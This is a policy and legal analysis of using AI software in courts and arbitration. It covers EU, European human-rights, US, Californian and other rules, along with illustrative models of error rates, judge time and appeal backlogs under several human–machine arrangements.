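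Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Suppose the judges in one court read every file, and those in another sign off after a minute. If people rate both courts 7 out of 10 for fairness, nobody can tell from the ratings which court's judges read the files. The second court is also much cheaper to run, so a court that used satisfaction surveys to decide how much review to pay for would pay for very little.

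Perceived fairness still matters for other reasons. Meliniotis cites research by Tyler (2006), which found that people accept losing more readily when they believe the decision-maker listened to them. But if the homeowner pays because she wrongly believes a judge read her file, the court has misled her into cooperating. It would be more honest to tell her which documents the judge opened and how long the judge spent on them. Researchers could also test whether people still rate a one-minute review as fair when they see these facts about it alongside the same facts about a thorough review.

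*Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2026) reports that giving reasons also makes public decisions seem fairer. This has the same weakness as evidence of a fair review, because a language model can write fluent reasons for either side. But reasons can also help the loser find a mistake, regardless of how they make people feel. If the stated reason is that "the parties never agreed to the extra work in writing", the builder can see that his text message is missing and appeal. A court could measure this by giving people the case documents and rulings that contain a known error, then counting how many people find it.

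## Which arrangements the law permits

Most legal systems let judges use software for help. Few specify when that help becomes deciding the case, or whether a machine may rule first if the parties have a right to go to a human judge. A rule in European data protection law comes closest to an answer, but its drafters gave online credit applications and recruitment as their examples.

### Automated decisions in EU data protection law

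Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

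An order to pay $10,500 has legal effects, so an EU court would need either legislation or both parties' explicit consent to let software decide the builder's case first. Both parties would also need a right to reach a human, give their side and challenge the ruling. These requirements leave room for a machine-first decision with an appeal, but rule out machine-only decisions about people. They don't rule out machine-only decisions about companies, which have no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR.

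The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 in a case about credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA explained its scoring method in broad terms but kept the details secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

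The CJEU held that the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU also reasoned that if the score didn't count as a decision, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation it couldn't give, and the agency, which could give one, wouldn't have to.

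This reasoning exposes courts to challenge if their judges sign drafts without reading the file. If a judge nearly always signs the draft, a party could argue that the draft is the decision and that Article 22 applies despite the signature. The same gap in protection could appear here, since a judge may know as little about her vendor's software as a bank knows about SCHUFA's formula.

The argument would need evidence, though, because the SCHUFA ruling rests on a factual finding about what the banks did (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A high rate of agreement with the drafts wouldn't be enough, since they may simply be good. A party would also need records of which documents the judge opened or how she rules without a draft.

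Some national courts have already found decisions to be automated despite a nominal human role. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several processes used by the ride platforms Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including the deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed these cases, but the court was not convinced that their part was much more than symbolic.

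The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a court using machine-first decisions could not treat a homeowner's silence as her consent. The article also allows decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Injury damages, which Vos suggested as an early use for machine decisions, depend on such data.

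### The AI Act's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act regulates software according to its intended purpose. Annex III (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) lists as high-risk any AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The annex also covers similar uses in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution.

High-risk software is legal, but its makers and users have to meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make clear that a company can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer.

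A system on the list can still avoid the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, or improves work that a person has already finished. This exception is never available for software that profiles people. The European Commission gives examples that cover most of the arrangements:

| What the software does | Arrangement | Likely status |
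|---|---|---|
| Assigns cases by judges' specialties and workload | Triage | Not high-risk |
| Sorts claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Triage | Exempt |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | Triage | High-risk, unless the checks are only technical |
| Drafts a judgment, a small-claims ruling or a payment order | Draft-and-sign | High-risk |
| Lists facts in the file that the judge's draft doesn't address | Second opinion | Exempt |
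| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Used before the judge decides | Not high-risk |

The distinction between the second and third rows is sensible because a wrong recommendation on admissibility can end a case. The last row is harder to defend. Choosing which events belong on a timeline is a kind of evaluation, yet the Commission assumes that such software only organizes the evidence. The Commission partly deals with this by treating linked tools as one system, so a timeline tool that feeds a drafting tool would share its high-risk status, but one that a judge uses on its own would not.

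The fifth row allows a tool to offer a second opinion by pointing out, for example, that the judge hasn't dealt with page 14, as long as it doesn't suggest what she should conclude. The Act has a separate exception for software that detects departures from earlier decisions (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the start of the wording). To qualify, the software must not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. A warning like China's would have trouble meeting that condition, because it reaches the judge while she can still change her draft and pushes her toward the usual answer.

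No article of the Act directly bans machine judges. The nearest thing to a ban is recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble. It says that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity" (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

That phrase is ambiguous when a machine decides first. If the homeowner can appeal, a human has the final say whenever she wants one. But if she doesn't appeal, the machine's decision is the last one in her case. A government that wanted such a scheme would rely on the first reading, and its opponents on the second. The CJEU has not decided which reading is correct.

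The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, an amending law moves the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which include most court software. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and won't bind courts even when final. Until December 2027, Article 22 is therefore more useful to a litigant in the EU who suspects that software decided her case.

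### A right to a human judge

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It covers the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including the UK. It doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, and the European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on an AI judge.

Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, collects the arguments that Article 6 already implies a human judge. The Convention dates from 1950, when nobody needed to specify that judges must be human. Software is not independent, because the people who build and train it control it. The court requires judges to consider the parties' arguments properly, which a machine arguably can't do. Farooqui also takes from Zou and Lefley the argument that respect for a litigant's dignity includes a hearing by someone who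 can understand her. European lawyers' associations and a UN special rapporteur on judicial independence have also called for a right to a human judge.

The argument from independence is strong wherever a ministry or a vendor can change the software without the judges' approval, but a judiciary could own and control its own system. Farooqui's worry that a machine can't explain itself in ordinary language applies more to risk scores than to language models, which can produce fluent explanations, though not always accurate ones. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on the technology, but a litigant might reasonably think that waiting three years for a human judge is no more dignified than being judged by a machine. Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time.

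Farooqui would require humans to make "or superintend" final decisions. "Superintend" could permit a machine-first system supervised by a judge, so even this case for a human judge leaves open how much the judge must do.

The more practical question may be whether a later human hearing cures the defects in a machine's first decision. The Strasbourg court's older cases on human decision-makers offer some guidance. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), the court accepted that a professional disciplinary body may fall short of Article 6 if a court with "full jurisdiction" over facts and law can review its decision. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), it accepted that officials may punish minor traffic offenses if the driver can take the case to a court that meets Article 6.

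But in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), the government argued that an appeal had made up for the trial judge's lack of impartiality, and the court refused to extend the same tolerance to an ordinary court. People are entitled to a proper tribunal at first instance too, at least unless the appeal court overturns the first ruling because of the defect.

A machine's place in the legal system may therefore matter as much as what it does. The *Öztürk* line supports letting software issue an administrative order if either party can take it to a judge for a completely fresh hearing, but *De Cubber* counts against the same arrangement if the state calls the software a court. Fresh review is also legally safer than deferential review, since a judge who can only correct clear errors may not have full jurisdiction. The Strasbourg court has accepted narrower review in specialized fields such as town planning,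 but a dispute over a roof is ordinary work for a court.

### Due process and judicial power in the United States

The US Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges who hold office "during good Behaviour" and whose pay Congress can't cut. These protections only make sense for people, so software can hardly exercise that power alone. It could probably make recommendations to a judge, as magistrate judges do. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court let a district judge decide based on a magistrate's report without hearing the witnesses again, because the judge still made the final decision. State courts follow their own constitutions, which differ.

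The guarantee of *due process*, which applies to federal and state government, governs how much procedure a person should get before the government takes something from her. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three things: what she stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to make a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Under this test, a machine's first ruling is easier to justify in an invoice dispute than in an eviction, and easier to justify in either case once someone has measured the machine's errors.

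Two older Supreme Court cases suggest that a second hearing can make up for an untrained judge but not for one who isn't neutral. *North v. Russell* (1976) concerned a Kentucky judge with no legal training who could send people to jail. The Court allowed this because the defendant could have a completely new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), a mayor tried traffic cases while his village depended on the fines. The Court held that a later new trial did not cure the problem, because the driver was entitled to a neutral judge from the start.

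By analogy, a full human hearing might make up for software that is merely less skilled than a judge. It would be less likely to do so when the software's owner gains from its mistakes, as Michigan's unemployment agency did from fraud penalties. A right to appeal also has to be usable. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), appeals were formally available, but a federal appeals court let people accused by Michigan's system pursue a due process claim because they said they never got proper notice.

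### California's SB 574

The enacted text of California's SB 574, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), binds arbitrators and lawyers but puts no direct duty on judges. Accounts of the law disagree about whether it controls judges or arbitrators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The confusion probably comes from earlier drafts. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, describes a version that would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff relied on generative AI for a ruling. Legislators agreed instead to require the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its AI standard every two years. The final law drops the two-year interval and requires the council only to revisit the standard publicly and revise it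 as necessary.

Arbitrators face a much stricter rule, which bars them from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Earlier versions contained more, including a rule in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* that arbitrators are responsible for every aspect of an award. The enacted text doesn't contain that rule, although GovBuddy's summary still mentions it.

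Lawyers must disclose to the court any use of generative AI in documents they submit, but a judge who drafts a ruling with AI only has to consider telling the parties. That is the wrong way round, because only the judge's ruling can bind them.

WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the law leaves open where permissible assistance ends and delegating part of a decision begins. An arbitrator can surely ask AI to correct her grammar, but she probably can't ask it which party has the better argument about the leak, even if she then thinks the question over herself.

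The hardest case is the AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill. The software analyzes the issues and drafts the award, and a person then revises it. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) asks whether the product's safeguards will satisfy lawmakers who insist on a human decision. On a plain reading, the law's phrase "any part" covers analyzing the issues, and the law has no exception for parties who agree to use the software. The association could answer that its arbitrators delegate nothing, since the parties choose the software before anyone appoints the arbitrator. This is a reasonable reading of the wording, but it would let arbitration companies avoid the rule by changing the order of the steps.

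A court might also hold that California has exceeded its authority. Federal law protects arbitration agreements against hostile state rules, and the Senate's analysis had already questioned the provisions on arbitrators, according to Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026).

Quebec reached a similar rule without a new statute. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), its Superior Court annulled an award in which the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent legal sources. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says this was apparently the first time a state court had set aside an AI-drafted award. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, stresses that parties who pick an arbitrator may expect that person to decide. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* gives a narrower reading, that using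 AI was not in itself the ground for annulment.

On either reading, the rule is hard to enforce against an arbitrator who checks the citations.

### Rules for judges in India, China and England

Court rules elsewhere mostly keep the decision with the judge but differ in how much help they allow. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy for the state's trial courts that forbids using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Courts may use approved tools for other work and must keep a record of each use. An AI draft that proposes an outcome would break the ban, but an AI translation of the builder's text message would not.

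In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that allows AI only to assist judges, however far the technology develops. AI output is for reference, and judges remain responsible for decisions and may stop using AI at any time. China's deviation warnings can comply with the letter of the opinion even though they make it harder for a judge to depart from similar cases.

The judiciary of England and Wales takes a lighter approach in its guidance for judges, which it updated in October 2025. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The guidance accepts the use of AI for summaries and administrative work but advises against it for legal research and analysis. It also says that judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, so a litigant may never learn that AI wrote a summary. Guidance of this kind depends on the judge's honesty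 and care, and a losing party can't enforce it directly.

### When consent counts

Consent could justify a machine's decision more easily in arbitration than in court, because an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. But consent has limits even in arbitration. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, so two French parties could agree by contract to follow a program's answer but couldn't turn that answer into an ordinary award.

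Consent also has to be free. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the Strasbourg court found that a speed skater had not freely given up her Article 6 rights, because she had to accept arbitration to compete professionally. The homeowner would have a similar complaint if every roofer in town used a contract that sent disputes to software. Consent is also doubtful under the GDPR's preamble where one side is much more powerful, particularly if that side is a public authority. An EU country that wanted machine-first decisions in its courts would therefore do better to pass a law than to rely on litigants' consent.

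Vos's injured claimant chooses between an answer from an AI in minutes and a judge in two years. If the wait is that long because the state pays for too few judges, the state is partly responsible for her choice. But refusing her the choice wouldn't get her a judge any sooner. A reasonable compromise is to let her choose and require the court to publish both waiting times, so that those responsible for the delay face public pressure if the gap grows.

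US federal courts have a good model for protecting the choice. Parties can agree to have a magistrate judge decide their whole case. The clerk must tell them that they can refuse without penalty, and judges learn how the parties answered only if everyone agreed. A court that offered machine decisions could copy this, so that the homeowner could insist on a human judge without fear of annoying that judge. In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), the Supreme Court held that consent to a judge without the Constitution's full protections can be implied from conduct but must be knowing and voluntary, so a homeowner who ignores a letter she didn't understand has not consented.

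She should also agree before she sees the ruling. Otherwise, whichever party lost would withdraw.

Others would limit machine decisions by the size of the claim, with or without consent. Vos expects them first in small disputes, and Briggs guesses that the public would accept them in a dispute over a kettle. An amount is easy to check, but it measures the wrong thing in several ways. Under a $5,000 limit, the builder's $12,000 claim would go to a judge, although the homeowner admits owing $8,500 and they disagree about only $3,500. A builder who preferred the machine could split his bill into three to stay under the limit. The same $3,500 may also matter little to a construction firm but equal two months' rent for the homeowner. The Commission's examples give small claims no special treatment, so software that drafts rulings on them is high-risk whatever the amount.

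A limit based on complexity comes closer to what matters, but someone has to decide which cases are complex. If the software does that, it also decides which cases it may judge. The Commission suggests that choosing between a single judge and a panel may already be a judicial assessment rather than an administrative one, and choosing between a judge and a machine is surely a bigger step.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by using features that a clerk can check and a party can dispute. Mayer Brown notes that the American Arbitration Association excludes cases that depend on witnesses' credibility. A court could also require that both sides have agreed, that the disputed amount is under a limit, that nobody could lose a home, and that a judge has already settled the legal question. The builder's case would fail the last requirement until a court ruled on whether a text message counts as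 writing. Software could then apply that ruling, and either party could still ask a judge to look at the message.

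## The arrangements compared on one caseload

Suppose a court receives 10,000 disputes a year like the one over the builder's extra $2,000. Each has only two possible outcomes, one of which is right. A judge working alone gets 10% of the cases wrong, and so does the machine. These inputs and the others in the calculations below are illustrative, because no court has measured them. The results can show which assumptions matter most, but not which arrangement would work best in a real court.

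The court issues 1,000 wrong rulings if judges decide every case and the same number if the machine does, so any improvement has to come from how the court combines them.

### Wrong rulings under each arrangement

Suppose the court uses triage to send the easier 60% of cases to the machine, which gets 4% of them wrong. Judges take the harder 40% and get 14% of those wrong. If *s* is the machine's share of the cases, *m* is its error rate on them and *j* is the judges' error rate on the rest,

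*error = sm + (1 − s)j*

The machine gets 240 of its 6,000 cases wrong and the judges get 560 of their 4,000 wrong. That makes 800, or 8.0%.

The judges are no worse than before. If they get 10% of all cases wrong and 14% of the hard ones, they must get about 7.3% of the easy ones wrong. They would have made 440 mistakes in the 6,000 easy cases, where the machine made 240, so the whole gain is 200 fewer mistakes. If the software sorted the cases at random, the court would again make 1,000 wrong rulings.

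In draft-and-sign, the machine drafts all 10,000 rulings and gets 1,000 wrong. Judges catch 40% of the wrong drafts and spoil 2% of the right ones. With *m* now the machine's error rate on all cases, *c* the share of wrong drafts that judges catch and *r* the share of right drafts that they spoil,

*error = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)r*

Judges miss the errors in 600 wrong drafts and change 180 right drafts to wrong rulings, so 780 rulings, or 7.8% of the caseload, are wrong. Right drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so wrongly changing another 1% of the right drafts adds as many wrong rulings as missing another 9% of the wrong ones.

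Under a machine-first arrangement, suppose parties appeal 30% of the wrong rulings and 5% of the right ones. Appeal judges change 80% of the wrong rulings that reach them and 10% of the right ones. If *a₁* and *u₁* are the appeal and success rates for wrong rulings, and *a₂* and *u₂* are the rates for right ones,

*error = m(1 − a₁u₁) + (1 − m)a₂u₂*

The judges receive 750 appeals, 300 against wrong rulings and 450 against right ones. They correct 240 wrong rulings and overturn 45 right ones, which leaves 805 wrong rulings, or 8.05%. If people appeal only 5% of the wrong rulings, the judges correct 40 and still overturn 45 right ones. The court then has 1,005 wrong rulings (10.05%), slightly more than it would have had without appeals.

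For a second opinion, suppose the court uses the hybrid confirmation tree, with a fresh judge settling disagreements between the first judge and the machine. If *j* and *m* are the first judge's and the machine's error rates, *b* is the share of cases that both get wrong and *t* is the fresh judge's error rate on the disputed cases,

*error = b + (j + m − 2b)t*

The part in brackets is the share of cases in which the first judge and the machine disagree, and each of these cases needs one extra decision. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and they disagree in 18%. The fresh judge makes 1,800 extra decisions and, at a 10% error rate, gets 180 wrong. Adding the 100 cases that the first judge and the machine both got wrong gives 280 errors, or 2.8% of cases.

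If the judge and the machine make the same mistake in 5% of cases, they disagree in only 10%. The fresh judge then makes 1,000 extra decisions and gets 100 wrong, but nobody notices the 500 shared mistakes. The total is 600 mistakes, or 6.0% of cases.

Both figures are optimistic, because disputed cases are likely to be harder than average. If the fresh judge gets 30% of them wrong, the figures rise to 6.4% and 8.0%. She may also tend to repeat the first judge's mistakes. In five of the six datasets that Berger and colleagues tested, people's answers were more closely related to each other than to the machine's. In the sixth, on rearrests, people's answers were slightly more closely related to the machine's than to each other. If that also happens in court, the machine and the first judge will make more of the same mistakes, which never produce a disagreement.

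Still, this arrangement beats a single judge as long as the fresh judge does better than a coin flip. If the fresh judge is right 50% of the time, the error rate is 10%, the same as a single judge's, however many mistakes the first judge and the machine share.

### What reverses the ranking

The second opinion ranks first whether it results in 280 or 600 wrong rulings. The other three arrangements are within 25 wrong rulings of each other, so their order isn't meaningful. The next table changes one input at a time and compares the result with the other arrangements' original figures, using 600 for the second opinion.

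| Input changed | From | To | Wrong rulings | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: easy cases the machine gets wrong | 4% | 5% | 860 | Last of the four |
| Draft-and-sign: wrong drafts caught | 40% | 60% | 580 | First |
| Draft-and-sign: right drafts spoiled | 2% | 5% | 1,050 | Worse than a judge alone |
| Machine-first: wrong rulings appealed | 30% | 60% | 565 | First |
| Machine-first: wrong rulings appealed | 30% | 5% | 1,005 | Worse than a judge alone |
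| Second opinion: cases both get wrong | 5% | 8% | 840 | Last of the four |
| Second opinion: disputes the fresh judge gets wrong | 10% | 30% | 800 | Behind draft-and-sign |

Some of these changes are plausible. Most bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have, so judges could easily turn more than 2% of right drafts into wrong rulings. If people appealed about 9% of wrong rulings and 2% of right ones, as in Michigan, the machine-first court would issue 946 wrong rulings, barely fewer than with no appeals.

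The machine's accuracy affects all four arrangements. In the next table, its overall error rate halves or doubles, and its error rate on the easy cases changes by the same factor. For the second opinion, half the mistakes made by the more accurate of the judge and the machine are on cases the other also gets wrong.

| Arrangement | Machine wrong in 5% | Machine wrong in 10% | Machine wrong in 20% |
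|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Machine-only | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Triage | 6.8% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Draft-and-sign | 4.9% | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| Machine-first | 4.3% | 8.05% | 15.6% |
| Second opinion | 3.5% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

With the best machine, triage does worse than the machine alone because the court still sends the hard cases to judges, who get 14% of them wrong. The machine would get only 9.5% of them wrong. A court that never revisits its triage rules could therefore lose accuracy as its software improves. With the worst machine, only the second opinion beats a judge working alone. The draft-and-sign figure in the first column is probably too low, because judges who rarely see a wrong draft may stop looking for one.

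So far only the machine-first rulings have been open to appeal, which makes the comparison unfair. Suppose parties could appeal every kind of ruling at the same rates and with the same success. The error rate for judges alone would fall from 10% to 8.05%, the same as for machine-first decisions. Triage would fall to about 6.5%, draft-and-sign to 6.4% and the second opinion to 5.0%. Machine-first decisions and judges alone would then tie for the highest error rate. When the machine and the judges are equally accurate, the case for letting the machine go first is that it saves judges' time.

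### What the judges' time buys

Suppose a judge needs an hour to decide a case, 20 minutes to check a draft and two hours to hear an appeal. Excluding appeals from their own rulings, judges need 10,000 hours to decide all 10,000 cases. Triage takes 4,000 hours of their time, draft-and-sign about 3,300 and machine-first decisions 1,500. The second opinion takes 11,800 hours if the judge's and the machine's errors are independent, and 11,000 if half of each one's errors fall on cases the other also gets wrong.

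A second opinion is worth the extra time. The first judge was wrong in half of the disputes, so a fresh judge who is right 90% of the time corrects 45 of every 100 disputed rulings and overturns five that were correct. That leaves 40 fewer mistakes, and avoiding each one takes 2.5 hours. If the fresh judge gets 30% of the disputes wrong, avoiding each mistake takes five hours.

But a court may not have those hours. If its judges have only 5,000 hours a year, they can decide 5,000 of the 10,000 cases on their own, or about 4,500 with second opinions, and the rest have to wait.

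Employment tribunals in Great Britain, where people decide the cases, are in about this position. In the year to March 2026 they received 50,000 claims from individuals and closed 26,000, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). At the end of that year 64,000 were open, or about two and a half years' work at the same pace. A more accurate process that closed even fewer cases would be hard to defend to someone who has lost her job and is waiting for a hearing.

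Combining two arrangements can help. Suppose the court lets the machine decide the 6,000 easy cases and uses second opinions only for the 4,000 hard ones, where the judge is wrong 14% of the time and the machine 19%. If both are wrong in 7% of the hard cases, they disagree in 19%, and another judge with a 14% error rate decides the cases where they disagree.

1. The machine gets 240 of the easy cases wrong.
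2. The judge and the machine share 280 mistakes in the hard cases.
3. The fresh judge decides 760 disputes and gets about 106 wrong.

In total, this arrangement produces about 626 wrong rulings, or 6.3%, and uses 4,760 hours of judges' time. It is nearly as accurate as giving every case a second opinion and takes less than half the time. These results depend on good triage and on hard cases taking no longer than average. If hard cases take 90 minutes each, the court needs 7,140 hours and has a backlog again.

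### The queue for appeals

A simple sum shows how a backlog grows:

*next year's backlog = this year's backlog + new cases − decided cases*

Even a court that can keep up will have a queue, because appeals don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. If both vary at random, a standard formula for a single queue gives the average time from filing an appeal to a decision, in years:

*W = 1/(C − A)*

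Here *C* is the number of appeals the court can decide in a year and *A* is the number that arrive. Suppose the machine-first court moves most of its judges to other work and keeps enough time to decide 800 appeals. With 750 arriving, the average wait is 1/50 of a year, or about a week. If appeals rise by 5%, it is about a month. If they rise by 10%, to 825, the backlog grows by 25 appeals a year. Keeping slightly less of the judges' time for appeals can therefore turn a short wait into a permanent backlog.

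The UK's social security tribunal shows how quickly this can happen. It hears appeals against officials' decisions about benefits, so it's a human version of deciding first and reviewing on appeal. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that from April to June 2026 the tribunal received 46,000 appeals, 55% more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000, only 9% more. The cases it closed were 37 weeks old on average.

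If the 7.5% of parties who appeal a machine's ruling waited that long and everyone else got a final answer at once, the average delay would be less than three weeks, which would not show how long those who appealed had waited.

### More claims when claims are cheap

AI can also lower the cost of bringing a claim. In a February 2026 speech reported by the Law Gazette, Vos said that the availability and cost of lawyers used to limit the number of claims, and that AI can now create claims free of charge. He said the number of claims had already begun to rise.

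Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, set out a simple model of who files. In their model, a person represents himself if his claim is worth between these two amounts:

*(1 − a)d/q* and *(L − (1 − a)d)/(k − q)*

Here *d* is the value of the time and effort he spends on drafting, *a* is the share of it that AI saves, and *L* is a lawyer's fee. His chance of winning is *q* without a lawyer and *k* with one. He doesn't file below the first amount, and he hires the lawyer above the second.

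Suppose drafting a claim without a lawyer takes $1,000 worth of effort, hiring one costs $3,000, and having one raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60%. People then represent themselves in claims worth $2,500 to $10,000. If AI saves 80% of the drafting effort, that range widens to $500 to $14,000. The builder, with his $12,000 claim, drops his lawyer, and people with claims between $500 and $2,500 file for the first time. A machine that ruled within a day would reduce the burden further by sparing them the wait and the hearing.

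No court has tried that, so the evidence covers cheaper drafting, not cheaper rulings. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that in US federal courts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. These cases also became more work, with the average number of docket entries (the filings, orders and hearings that a court records) in a case's first 180 days rising from 16.9 to 23.3.

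Estimates of the effect on the total number of cases vary. Shah and Levy count 14.4% more civil filings in 2025 than the average before AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, finds that the average quarter since ChatGPT's release had 54.7% more filings by self-represented plaintiffs than the average quarter before it, but only 2.9% more civil filings overall. The court in the machine-first example has little spare capacity. An increase of 2.9% would bring 772 appeals, which it could still decide in about two weeks each, but an increase of 14.4% would bring 858, and the backlog would grow by 58 a year.

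It isn't certain that AI caused the increase. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and that self-represented federal filings grew by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the last big recession (MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). Zhang and colleagues, who have the best comparison so far, find that self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 after adjusting for the earlier trend. The comparison rules out changes that affected every kind of case in a district, but not rising consumer debt, which would affect prisoners much less. All three researchers work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, though their court figures don't depend on those tests.

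The British evidence has the same problem. Barry Clarke, who heads the employment tribunals in England and Wales, sees "absolutely no sign" of the economic downturn that usually precedes a rise in claims, and he points to AI. But employment lawyers also point to the Employment Rights Act 2025 (IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise*). The tribunals also closed 6% fewer individual claims from April to June 2026 than a year earlier, while receiving 28% more, according to the Ministry of Justice, so the backlog would probably have grown even without new claims from AI.

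The new claims may be weaker, or at least harder to judge. Cohen-Sasson used writing style to flag complaints that AI had probably drafted. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged ones were no more likely to win. IBTimes UK describes a health service employee who used a chatbot to write a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He told the judge that he meant to rely on about a tenth of it but couldn't say which parts. A machine could read all 282 pages in seconds, but his employer would still have to answer them, and an appeal judge might have to address them too.

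People can use the same tools to appeal. In Australia's Federal Court, appeals by people who lost in a lower court or tribunal make up much of the recent increase in filings, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*.

If AI helped people in a machine-first court appeal 60% of the wrong rulings and 15% of the right ones, and the judges were as accurate as before, wrong rulings would fall from 805 to 655, but appeals would rise from 750 to 1,950. A court that can decide 800 appeals a year would have 1,150 waiting after the first year, and the next person to appeal would wait about 17 months. Deciding all 1,950 would take judges 3,900 hours. That is much less than the 10,000 hours they would need to decide every case, so the court could keep up if it still had the judge time it saved by using AI.

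More filings can also mean more wrong rulings, even when the error rate falls. If fast, cheap decisions doubled the number of cases to 20,000, the machine-first court would issue 1,610 wrong rulings at its usual error rate of 8.05%, compared with 1,000 from judges deciding the original 10,000. But more than 9,000 of the extra cases would be decided correctly, including some for people with small claims who previously got no ruling. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the new claims are valid and how much it costs people to defend themselves against the rest.

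### Who is left with the errors

Of the 805 wrong rulings in the original machine-first example, nobody appealed 700, or about 87%. Judges considered another 60 on appeal but failed to correct them, and the remaining 45 were right until a judge changed them.

American health insurance suggests how large this group can be. In 2024, private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a government-funded program mainly for older people, refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*). That is about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody contested. If only one in ten of the uncontested refusals was wrong, about 360,000 wrong refusals were left in place, almost as many as were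 overturned on appeal. These figures cover refusals by people as well as software.

The choice of statistic can also hide this group. Claimants for the UK's main disability benefit won 67% of their tribunal hearings from April to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice. But DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports that tribunals overturned only 3% of initial decisions. Officials look much worse by the first figure than by the second, but neither counts wrong decisions that never reached a hearing. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal to a tribunal, and only 34% of those who completed that step appealed.

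With triage, the software's mistakes may be concentrated in a small group. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 cases are unusual ones that the software wrongly classified as easy, and it gets 40% of them wrong. Those cases account for 120 of its 240 mistakes. The error rate for the other 5,700 is about 2%, so a person with an unusual case is 19 times as likely as the others to get a wrong ruling, and would have been better off with a judge.

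In draft-and-sign, the 600 wrong drafts that judges miss will tend to be the ones with the hardest mistakes to see. The other 180 errors affect people whose draft ruling was right until a judge changed it. With a second opinion, in the version with shared errors, the judge and the machine agreed on 500 of the 600 wrong rulings. The parties who lost those 500 cases may find it especially hard to persuade anyone that the ruling is wrong, because two separate decisions went against them.

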